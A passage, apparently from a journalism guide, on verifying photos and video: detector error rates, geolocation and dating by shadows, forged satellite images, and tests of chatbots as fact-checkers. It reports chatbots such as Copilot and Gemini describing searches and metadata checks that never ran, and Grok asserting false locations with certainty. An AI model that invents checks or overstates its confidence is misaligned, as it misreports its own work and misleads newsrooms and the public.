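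Abstention works well if few of a detector's mistakes have extreme scores. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a combination of five detectors that misclassified 106 of 2,000 images. Only seven of those mistakes had scores above 90% or below 10%, so sending everything in between to a person would have caught the other 99. The reviewer's workload would also depend on how many correct verdicts fell in that range.

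Abstaining when a score falls between 10% and 90% can't catch confident errors. Hive gave the café video 96.9%, which would have been accepted under this rule. Individual detectors in Postiglione and colleagues' test were confidently wrong about 32% of the home videos, with scores more than 0.7 away from the truth.

A tool's accuracy can also look better if the tool gives no verdict on difficult files. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of files that received a verdict, separately from accuracy, and an editor comparing vendors needs both numbers.

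### How much an error-free test proves

All these calculations depend on measured error rates, and a short test without errors proves little. If a tool's true false-alarm rate is r, the chance that it makes no false alarms on n genuine files is (1 − r)^n. Statisticians often rule out a rate if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. For 15 files, this rules out only rates above about 18%. Hive and Sightengine made no false alarms in NewsGuard's test, but their true rates could still be higher than the 13.33% average for all five tools.

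If a detector makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Showing that its false-alarm rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 genuine files, of the kind the newsroom receives, with no false alarms.

Ali's larger test shows why the number of genuine photographs tested matters. One open-source classifier made no false alarms on the first 200 but made one on the full 2,000. Hive also made none on the 200, but Ali calculates that its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.83%. This is higher than the 1.5% given by the rule of three because Ali allowed a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Hive caught 84% of the AI images. If its false-alarm rate were 1.83% and 50 of 1,000 files were fake, about 29% of the files it flagged would be genuine.

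## Working out where and when footage was filmed

Even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged the footage of the Madrid street vendors or the 2020 market fire, because only the claimed place or date was false. Fact-checkers expose such items by working out where they were filmed (geolocation) and when (chronolocation). AI models have become good at suggesting a place, but someone still has to confirm the suggestion, which takes longer.

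### From clues to a confirmed match

A person usually begins by listing details in the picture that vary by region, such as the script on signs, road markings, electricity poles, roofs and plants. Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players locate Google Street View images. He explains in Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* that he starts with roads and poles, which are often the same throughout a country, then looks at vegetation, landscape and architecture. In one picture, a white house with a red hip roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the region to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

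The next step is to find candidate places within the region. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other expert players. In one, a mixture of wooden and concrete poles pointed to Argentina, while a chalet-style house and dry scrub suggested the hills around Córdoba. The player then compared the angle of a mountain ridge with that of the road and found on the map that Provincial Route 1 in San Luis fitted both.

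To confirm a candidate location, a verifier has to compare the picture with satellite or street-level imagery of the place and match things that don't move, such as roof outlines, window spacing, road junctions and the shape of a ridge. If a minaret stands directly in front of a water tower in the frame, the camera must have been somewhere on the straight line through both on the map. A second pair of aligned features gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross.

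The verifier should also look for differences. Many towns have a mosque, a roundabout and a row of shops, so ten common features can fit the wrong town. A single large building that should be visible but isn't may be enough to rule a town out. Before rejecting it, the verifier needs to check the date of the reference image, because the building may have been built or demolished since.

### How models arrive at a place

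*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two older kinds of geolocation software. One divides the Earth into cells and picks the most likely cell for a picture. The other searches a collection of photographs with known coordinates for the closest match, so it does badly in places that few people have photographed. Chatbots that accept images usually write a place name or coordinates instead, drawing on associations between sights and places in their training data. Some can also search the web.

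A chatbot's answer is therefore a hypothesis, even when it gives coordinates to six decimal places. Its explanation may not be evidence either. Talreja and colleagues gave models 500 Street View scenes and no tools, yet some answers cited checks on Google Maps, Street View or Google Earth. For a blurred bus stop in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reported that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village. Models also described road signs that weren't there and treated common objects as unique to one country. Gemini, for example, placed a Czech road in Germany because of a roadside post.

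The researchers scored each model's explanations from 0 to 100 by how closely they agreed with an expert's. Experts' explanations scored about 57 when compared with one another, because two good players may notice different things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. A program that knew the location but never saw the picture scored 18, and some small open models scored only a little higher. Many of the experts' clues were tiny, such as distant snow poles or stripes on the end of a bridge, and the models tended to miss them.

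Some tools follow the human procedure more closely. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), describes an open-source program called Geo-Sleuth. The program reads any metadata and visible text, runs a reverse image search and lists candidate locations. It then compares the picture with satellite images and street-level panoramas, and a language model examines only the few closest candidates. The program's report includes coordinates, an error radius and the images that support the match. An editor can check those images against the original picture, whereas coordinates alone are much harder to check.

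### Bellingcat's tests in 2025

In June 2025 Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate 25 of its own holiday photos, taken on every continent, and used Google Lens reverse image search as a control. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, and the rest did worse.

Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with newer models. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, GIJN's republished version of Bellingcat's report, explains that the testers dropped five photos that had appeared in the first article. They scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the right street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose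 the wrong country. OpenAI had meanwhile removed the option to select o4-mini-high, so a newsroom that relied on it would have lost accuracy without choosing to switch.

One of the photos showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many of the older models answered Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. The guess was reasonable, but Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so comparing the photo with a picture of the pier would have ruled it out. GPT-5 Pro and Thinking put the beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

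### Which pictures and which regions

Larger tests of models from 2024 and 2025 gave very different results depending on the pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 placed 61% of one set of photos within 1 km of their true location. The photos in this set resembled social media posts, and about 85% of them contained some text. On 500 street scenes from around the world, the same model placed only 11.6% within 100 km.

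In IMAGEO-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 4.2 km on 6,152 street images from 396 cities, meaning that half its answers were closer than that. But the researchers had removed images without clear clues. On photos of American businesses and parks posted by Google Maps users, many taken indoors, the median error was 150 km.

The mean error on the street images was 216 km, about 50 times the median, because a few answers were wrong by thousands of kilometres. Later models show the same pattern. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports a median error of 9 km and a mean of 521 km for Gemini 3 Flash. An editor who has seen the tool locate several pictures almost correctly has little warning that its next answer may be on the wrong continent.

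Accuracy also depended on the region. In IMAGEO-Bench, the strongest models named the right country almost every time in North America, Russia and Australia, and all ten models did well in the United States, Australia and western Europe. Accuracy dropped sharply in some other countries. Li and colleagues suggest that these countries were probably less common in the training data, which is plausible, but they could not test this without access to the companies' data. The models were weakest in places where a newsroom may also have few staff and little street-level imagery to check the answer against. They also did worse on rural, natural and indoor scenes than on city streets.

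A model's stated confidence wasn't a reliable guide to its accuracy. Some models were more accurate when they were more confident, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more confident than OpenAI's o3 and only slightly more accurate on the street images.

Tests with unpublished pictures rule out that a model has seen the photo before. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested nine models on 100 private photos, mostly European. Gemini 3 Pro named the exact location of 66%, came within 50 km on 78% and got the country right on 93%. However, naming the right city could be enough to count as "exact". The sample also seems smaller than stated, because nearly every percentage in the results corresponds to a whole number of photos out of 41. The 66% may therefore mean 27 out of 41.

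In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a harbour at Marzamemi in Sicily for Tyre in Lebanon when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and for a resort in Crete when the prompt asked it to alternate observations and inferences. Palm trees, boats and evening light fit all three places. In another case, the second prompt led the model to the right park in Milan, which Di Gisi and colleagues credit to its checks against outside sources. But their description of the experiment mentions no map or search tool, so the model may have made up these checks, as happened in the Georgia Tech study.

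### How current models do

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reported a test of AI models on 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The models had no tools or metadata. Anthropic compared their results with those from an earlier study of GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01%.

| Model or players | Median error | Within 1 km |
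|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Top GeoGuessr players, on other images | 151 km | not given |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman ability to locate outdoor photos. The comparison with human players is loose, because the players could look around and move through Street View scenes, while the models saw single photographs. On the same material, the experts in the Georgia Tech study did better than the models of the time. Casapu named the right country for 97% of scenes and the best model for 91%, though the players could sometimes use a compass that the models lacked. Results also depend heavily on which people a study compares with its models. In *GeoAgent* (2026), which let models move through street imagery, the human reference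 had a median error of 996 km, compared with 5 km for Gemini 3 Flash.

When geolocation models are tested on public photos, one person's pictures may be in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well by recognising the photographer's habits rather than the place. *Where or Who?* (2026) finds that this "photographer leakage" can reverse the ranking of models. Chatbots may also have been trained on geotagged Flickr photos. To address this, Anthropic tested its models on photos newer than their training data and got similar results.

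Bellingcat avoided the problem by using 52 photos that had never been online. For this October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho chose harder pictures than in the 2025 rounds and required a single set of coordinates (*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half the photos within 25 km, and several placed at least ten, about a fifth, within 1 km. None came close to finding the exact spot every time. The share within 1 km is close to Anthropic's 23.7%, although the two tests used different photos and instructions.

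Postma and Ramalho also explain why a common way of scoring these tests can mislead a verifier. GeoGuessr's scoring rule, which researchers worked out from the game, gives an answer that is d kilometres off

score = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492.7)

An answer 500 m from the camera earns 4,998 points and one 5 km away earns almost as many, 4,983, even though the first may be in the right neighbourhood and the second in another town. Bellingcat therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

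A month later, The Paper tested AI tools on ten photos from staff members' phones, each from a different country. The median error was 390 m for the free version of ChatGPT, 630 m for Geo-Sleuth, 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth each placed six of the ten photos within 1 km. ChatGPT could look things up, which partly explains why it did so much better than the models in Anthropic's test. For a picture from the Chilean coast, it identified a pier and found a government decree that mentioned one in the bay of Porvenir. But ten photos and a single run are too few to rank the tools, as The Paper's fact-checkers caution.

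The fact-checkers also rated the photos for difficulty beforehand, but the ratings didn't predict the models' errors well. The photo they rated easiest showed a bus stop and a landmark building in Los Angeles, and Gemini placed it in Japan. Yet all six tools came within a kilometre on a photo from Spain that was rated medium difficulty. An editor therefore can't assume that an answer is reliable because the photo looks easy. The fact-checkers also noted that if the first candidate is wrong, a tool that searches can keep turning up material that seems to support it.

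Anthropic's post includes a case of this kind, though the models did no searching. The photo showed the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town. Mythos 5 identified the location correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus eventually answered Melbourne, Australia.

### Asking a model to confirm a claimed place

Eyewitness photos and videos usually come with a claimed location, so an editor may ask a chatbot whether it is right. Models are worse at checking a claimed location than their skill at guessing locations would suggest. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested five models on street photos from 30 cities, asking whether each photo was taken within 150 m of a named place. In the false claims, the named place was up to 6 km away.

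Overall, the models accepted 37.7% of the false claims and stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of those wrong answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true claims and 35.1% of false ones. Opus 5 was stricter, accepting 47.2% of true claims and 13.1% of false ones. If half the claims an editor checks are true, a "yes" from Gemini is right about 73% of the time and a "yes" from Opus about 78%.

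Most of the errors involved nearby places. Zhang and Wang's figures imply that Gemini accepted about 79% of false claims 150 to 300 m off, but only about 19% of those 3 to 6 km off. When the researchers swapped in a photo from another continent, the five models together accepted 5% of the claims. A chatbot may therefore detect that a picture captioned as Paris shows somewhere in Asia, but it's unreliable for establishing which of two neighbouring streets a shooting happened in.

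The same study tested the effect of adding a sentence such as "I took this photo near X" to an open question, where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from the camera. At sites where the pictures offered few clues, the typical answer was about as far from the true location as X was, as it would be if the model had just repeated the hint. Warning the model that the user might be mistaken helped a little at sites with clear clues and not at all elsewhere. Requiring it to fill in a checklist of visual evidence made no measurable difference.

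A verifier who wants an independent suggestion should therefore ask the AI for the location before mentioning the caption, then match the picture against imagery as described above.

### Setting limits on the date

Knowing the place makes it easier to find the date, because weather, buildings and the position of the sun all depend on where the camera was. Most evidence gives only an earliest or a latest possible date.

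Footage can't have been filmed after its earliest known copy appeared. That was enough to disprove the caption on the Madrid video, but not to show when the traders were filmed. A search can also miss an older copy in a private chat or on a deleted account, so a clip may be older than it seems.

Construction can establish the earliest date a clip could have been filmed. If a satellite image from 1 May shows a building without a roof and the clip shows the roof finished, the clip dates from after 1 May. Demolition can establish the latest date, since a clip that shows a building standing must date from before it was demolished. Shopfronts, advertisements and road markings can narrow the range further if the newsroom finds dated pictures of the same street.

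Weather records are more useful for ruling out a date than for confirming one. A dry street at an hour when the nearest weather station recorded heavy rain casts serious doubt on the claimed time, though showers can be local. Sunshine that matches the records proves little, because most places have many sunny days.

Chatbots can overlook evidence of this sort even when it's widely known. Staff at WITNESS, an organisation that supports people who document human rights abuses on video, describe a test in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation based on public material.) In July 2025 a fire destroyed a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq. The testers used AI to restore the building in a photograph taken after the fire, and added a security-camera timestamp of 10:45 on 15 October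 2025. When they asked Gemini when the picture was taken, it cited the shadows and the activity in the street to support 10:45. It mentioned the fire only after they asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now.

### Calculating the time from a shadow

Shadows can be checked by calculation, without any knowledge of the news. The sun's altitude is its angle above the horizon. For a vertical pole on level ground, the tangent of the altitude is the pole's height divided by the length of its shadow. The altitude is related to the place, the date and the time by

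sin(altitude) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon on that date. It varies between about 23.4° north in June and 23.4° south in December. The hour angle is the time from solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees at 15° per hour.

Suppose a caption says that a video is from 28 February at 27° north, and a pole in it casts a shadow exactly as long as the pole is high. The altitude is then 45°. The declination on that date is about −8°, with the minus sign for south. Rearranging the formula gives

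cos(hour angle) = (0.707 + 0.063) / 0.882 = 0.873

The hour angle is therefore about 29.2°, and dividing by 15 gives 1 hour 57 minutes. The same shadow length occurs that long before and after solar noon.

The direction of the shadow shows which of the two possible times is right. In this example it points roughly north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon, so a verifier who has already geolocated the clip can tell them apart. The verifier also has to convert solar noon to clock time. In Minab, Iran, solar noon on 28 February is at about 11:54, which makes the two possible times about 9:57 and 13:51.

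An error of about 7% in measuring a shadow's length can shift the estimated time by some 13 minutes, because it changes the sun's calculated altitude from 45° to about 43° or 47°. Such errors are easy to make when the ground slopes or the shadow runs towards the camera. The method can show that a clip said to be from late afternoon was filmed in the morning, but it usually can't establish whether an explosion came before or after an announcement made within ten minutes of it.

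If the date is unknown, a shadow's length reveals very little about when footage was filmed. At 27° north, a pole's shadow equals its height twice a day from about the end of January to mid-November. If the verifier can also measure the shadow's direction, the two measurements give the sun's declination, the latitude where it is directly overhead. But the sun usually has the same declination on two dates a year, once moving north and once moving south. A shadow that fits 28 February fits mid-October equally well, so the verifier needs other evidence, such as the crops in a field, to choose between them.

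The date is also sensitive to error. In this example, a 2° mistake in the sun's altitude shifts it by about four days. Near the June and December solstices, the same mistake can shift it much further because the sun's declination barely changes for weeks.

### Automated checks of a claimed time

Software can make the same comparison. Zhang and Wang describe two earlier systems that test whether a picture fits a claimed time and place. A 2018 system by Li and others (not the IMAGEO-Bench team) estimated the sun's position from a single shadow and compared it with the position implied by the timestamp and coordinates. It caught 91.5% of falsified photographs. In 2022 Padilha and others trained a network to assess directly whether a picture fits its claimed time and place, which raised accuracy on altered timestamps from 59.0% to 81.1%.

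As with AI detectors, neither figure alone is enough to judge how far a newsroom could rely on a flag. A system that relies on shadows also can't date an indoor scene or a clip filmed at night. Even when it works, it would pass a video filmed at the same hour and date in an earlier year, because it only checks the claimed time against daylight.

General-purpose models may help to find clues to a date. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, said in April 2025 that they had "improved dramatically" at locating and dating images since 2023, but that people still had to check the results (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the Tow Center's test, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, chatbots were more successful with places than with dates, so dating seems to be the harder task.

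### Fakes that copy a real place

All the methods so far depend on a camera having recorded the scene, but a model may also return coordinates for a scene that never existed. The WITNESS team generated a grainy night video labelled "CCTV – Gaza Border" and gave it to ChatGPT. It suggested two real border crossings as possible locations and did not identify the video as artificial.

A fake that starts from a photograph of a real street is harder to catch, because its buildings can match satellite imagery and its shadows can fit the hour of the original photograph. In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated what appeared to be security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Some investigators judged it genuine after matching the buildings and comparing the video with other verified footage, and one worked out the coordinates of two impacts. But specialists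 who examined it with AI detection tools pointed to blurring in parts of the image and the odd way the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians, which suggested that somebody had altered it.

The disagreement was never resolved. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened, and the geolocation may well have been correct whichever side was right about the video. An editor could safely have reported a strike on that street, but using the video to show how many people it hit would have been much riskier, because that was in dispute.

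The WITNESS team wrote that generators still struggled to reproduce a real location well enough to pass careful examination, but expected this to change. Verifiers can look for details that a forger's source photograph may have lacked, such as a recent change to a shopfront or the side of a building that appears only when the camera turns. The best support is footage of the same moment shot by another witness from a different angle, but the newsroom still has to make sure that the second witness is real and independent of the first.

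### Forged satellite images

Forgers can also fake the reference imagery. In early 2026 the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper linked to the state, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone had destroyed it. *Fact check* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, found that the site was an American naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the "before" picture, a genuine Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, and the shapes of some buildings had changed.

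Parked cars helped to expose the forgery. According to the Taipei Times, a row of them appeared in identical positions in the Google Earth image and the picture of the destroyed base. For the picture to be real, the cars would have had to stay in the same places for about a year and survive the strike. By the time it was exposed, the fake had millions of views in several languages.

Matching the picture to a map would have revealed that the country was wrong but not that the damage was fake, because the layout of the base was real. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and DW notes that authentic satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. A reporter who knew about the attack could easily have corrected the country and still used the forged picture.

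DW also found fake images of burning oil tanks in Qatar, posted by an account that impersonated the Chinese satellite company MizarVision. The tanks matched a real site on Google Earth, but somebody had added nearly identical columns of smoke. A company's logo on a satellite image therefore doesn't prove that the image came from that company. A newsroom should get the image from the provider's own archive, with the date and coordinates of capture, before using it to verify anything else.

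Comparing a picture with satellite imagery works when the provider has a suitable image and is willing to release it. After a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its imagery to show that pictures of the civilian terminal on fire were fake. During the Iran war, however, many commercial providers restricted public access to high-resolution images to prevent their use in military targeting. A newsroom that received a picture of supposed damage in those weeks might have had no recent satellite image to compare it with.

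## Chatbots that return a complete verdict

A chatbot will answer all of a verifier's questions at once. Someone who uploads a picture and asks whether it is real usually gets a few paragraphs on whether a camera took it, and where, when and at what event, often with a list of the checks behind the answer. On X, people can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and get a public reply there without uploading anything.

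### Searching with a description

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, tested how chatbots arrive at these answers. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the model usually starts by describing the picture in words, noting details such as a number plate or a style of roof. It writes search queries from those notes, so the search engine receives only words and never the picture. The model then reads the pages that come back, refines the queries and writes an answer.

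Reverse image search services such as TinEye and Google's image search compute a fingerprint from a picture's colours, shapes and textures, then look for matches in an index of pictures already online. An exact match leads to pages that published the photograph, often with the photographer's name. If the index has no copy, the search finds no exact match, whereas a description of the picture nearly always fits something.

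One of the Tow Center's photographs showed a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. The ChatGPT model o4-mini-high placed it in Ukraine during the first weeks of Russia's invasion. Both this photograph and an Associated Press photograph of a shelled home in Kharkiv show a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, but the rooms are clearly different when the pictures are viewed side by side.

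Even a search that matches the picture itself can mislead if software then summarises the matching pages. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested Google's image search, which can put an AI-written summary above its results. For at least ten misleading clips, the summary failed to recognise a fake or gave false information. In one case, it described a still from a video that appears to show a beach in Goa, India, as people on Dover Beach in England, matching the false caption people had been sharing.

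Google blamed the search results, which included posts that paired the picture with the false claim. That is a fair explanation, but a fact-checker looking at the same results would sort them by date and open the oldest, whereas the summary repeated a caption from a later copy. The summaries also changed from one search to the next. For two frames moments apart in the same video game clip, one summary described an air-defence gun and the other a SpaceX rocket launch.

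### The Tow Center's ten photographs

The Tow Center gave seven models ten news photographs from prominent agencies and asked them to confirm that each was real and to identify its location, date and source. A fact-checker could have done this fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search. Fourteen of the 280 queries produced the right location, date and photographer.

Those 14 answers were 5% of the total, a figure that may understate how often the models succeeded when asked for the full details. The total works out to four queries for each pairing of the seven models, which include two versions of ChatGPT, with the ten photographs. Columbia Journalism Review doesn't explain how the four queries differed. If one of them asked only whether the picture was real, a correct reply to it could not have met the standard.

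GPT-5, the newest model in the test, was fully correct just over a quarter of the time. If that is a share of its 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six models together gave about three. GPT-5 did better when it appeared to run a real reverse image search and returned links to pages with the actual photograph, but it didn't do this consistently.

One of the other correct answers shows that a search by description can succeed. Perplexity, a search chatbot, got only one of the ten photographs right, a picture of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. It identified a European number plate, stucco buildings with stone or brick trim, and brown floodwater, and used these details to work out the flood and the date. It then searched for photographers who had covered the flood and found the right one.

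Grok identified many of the same details in that photograph, along with a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy, then chose Italy because the other details were European. A person would give the shirt almost no weight, since people wear clothes with the names of places they have never visited. The mistake also spoiled the rest of the answer, because a model that has the wrong place then looks for the date and photographer of the wrong flood.

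In another photograph, most models recognised the Vatican but mistook Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, usually Francis. This led them to the wrong date and photographer.

All ten photographs were genuine, but every model classified at least one as AI-generated. The worst, o4-mini-high, misclassified six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough reverse search had not found it in reputable outlets or agencies, including Reuters. Even if the search had been thorough, finding no copy would have been poor evidence of fakery, for the same reason that a missing signed record is. In some cases a model classified a downloaded photograph as AI-generated and a screenshot of it as real, or the reverse.

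Turning on "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking", which search more slowly and elaborately, didn't help much. The models declined to answer less often but weren't necessarily right more often, so an editor would have received more complete reports, many of them wrong.

### Invented reports of method

Some answers also described checks that never took place. The researchers uploaded a screenshot of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to Microsoft's Copilot. The screenshot had no camera metadata, but Copilot reported that it had read the file's metadata, run the picture through three reverse image search services, calculated the position of the sun with a Bellingcat tool and searched American copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

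The mistake of naming Moscow is easy to catch. If a similar report wrongly named a plausible town in Myanmar, the error would be much harder to spot, because the report lists exactly the steps a careful verifier would take. A language model describes its method the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by producing likely text. Verification reports usually list standard checks, so the model is likely to list them whether or not any program ran them.

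An editor can therefore count a chatbot's search only if there is evidence of it to open, such as a link to the matching photograph or a record of the query kept by the software rather than the model. Even if the link works, the editor needs to open it and check what it shows, as people who asked Grok about a school in Iran found.

### The school and the graves in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reports that the strike killed 156 people and holds the United States responsible. Video of people gathered in front of the ruined building spread on X, and users asked Grok where and when it was filmed.

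*Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, collected the replies. Grok first placed the video in Peshawar, Pakistan, after the Taliban attack on a school there in December 2014. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. A user pointed this out, and Grok answered that the crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris and a silver car "all match exactly".

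Grok told other users that the video was from Kabul, where an attack in May 2021 had killed dozens of schoolgirls. Later on 1 March, it told some users that the video was from Minab after all, and put the match at 100%. When people accused it of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification".

The features Grok listed as proof would fit almost any bombed school, so it may have been matching a description rather than the footage, though nobody outside the company can see what it did. The correct answer cited news reports of the strike. All three answers sounded equally certain, so a user who saw only one had no way to tell whether it was right.

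Reporter Nilo Tabrizy had already matched the building in the video to a site in Minab on 28 February and posted its coordinates, which anyone could check on a satellite map. The BBC verified other clips of the aftermath. On 4 March DW confirmed that the footage was authentic, in response to a viral post that placed it in Peshawar.

Chatbots also gave wrong locations for a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves for the victims. Gemini placed the graves in Turkey and, when challenged, gave other wrong answers. Grok placed them in Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave other users a different explanation, according to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* by the Persian-language fact-checking outlet Factnameh (2026). Factnameh confirms that the graves were in Minab.

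Satellite imagery and photographs of the site from other angles, all independent of the first photographer, established the location. Others could also visit the cemetery later, and PBS's *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks* published an Associated Press photograph, taken months afterward, of a woman among the children's graves.

Chatbots had made this kind of error before. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared photographs of troops sleeping on floors during their deployment to Los Angeles. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had published the photographs first. PolitiFact traced a claim that they were taken in Afghanistan in 2021 to wrong answers from ChatGPT and Grok.

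### Hundreds of answers about one video

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) gives a better idea of how often a chatbot contradicts itself than individual cases do, because its researchers could compare hundreds of Grok's public replies about the same video. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025 and used another AI model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

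One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by its users, 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34% if it includes replies that confirmed the damage but named another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. NPR (2025) quotes one reply that the video "likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic".

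So Grok was usually right not to confirm the video, but it erred often enough that anyone who wanted a confirmation could probably get one by asking repeatedly. If the replies were independent, a person who asked three times before the note appeared would have had a 67% chance (1 − 0.69³) of getting at least one reply that confirmed the damage at Tel Aviv. They could then have shared a screenshot of that reply without the other two.

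Some replies misdescribed the footage. Grok reported that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Others relied on evidence that did not show the footage was real. For a second AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited real coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were good evidence that the conflict was under way but had no bearing on whether a camera had recorded this scene.

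Grok began citing the community note within a minute of its appearance and did so 67 times, although a few replies still treated the video as real. DFRLab also found that Grok was consistent about one claim, a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. In more than 170 replies, it answered that it could not verify the story. The rumour was a text claim, so Grok didn't have to interpret a picture.

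A later test suggests that chatbots are generally better with text. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots did "surprisingly well" when NPR and NewsGuard asked them 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. Good results on such questions are not evidence that the same chatbot can date a video.

### Tests of newer models

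Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and up to three Gemini models. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions they asked, so we can't calculate an error rate, but the errors are of familiar kinds.

Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as showing Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also named a street and claimed the footage matched a clip first posted by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of the 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. In other cases the chatbots corrected their answers once there was a fact check to cite, which was too late to help the fact-checkers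 who wrote it.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The second objection is serious because a model that can't open the post has to answer from the wording of the question. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the claims when staff tried them again. But staff ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted Google about the errors, when Full Fact's articles were probably already online, so it doesn't show how Gemini would have done earlier.

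Four consumer chatbots were asked to verify a picture from September 2026 that seemed to show Elon Musk balancing cutlery on his finger at a White House state dinner. The picture was an altered version of a photograph by Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images, and the original was widely available online. *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (Novak, 2026) reports that Grok insisted the picture was real because the people, clothing and room matched the documented event. Those details did match, but they would also match in an altered photograph of a real dinner.

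ChatGPT and Gemini correctly labelled the picture as fake, while Copilot returned the answer that there wasn't enough evidence either way. Gemini's stated reason was that the fork and spoon looked warped and fused, but a cleaner edit would not leave that flaw. Comparing the picture with the Getty original reveals the edit, however clean it is.

Chatbots have also become better at recognising some AI-made pictures, at least those made with their own company's tools. In late 2025 AFP's *When AI tries to identify AI* reported that Gemini had called a supposed protest photo genuine although Google's AI had made it. NewsGuard later found that Gemini recognised all five test images from a newer Google generator, but did badly on video from OpenAI's Sora. Gemini can look for Google's watermark, which probably explains the difference.

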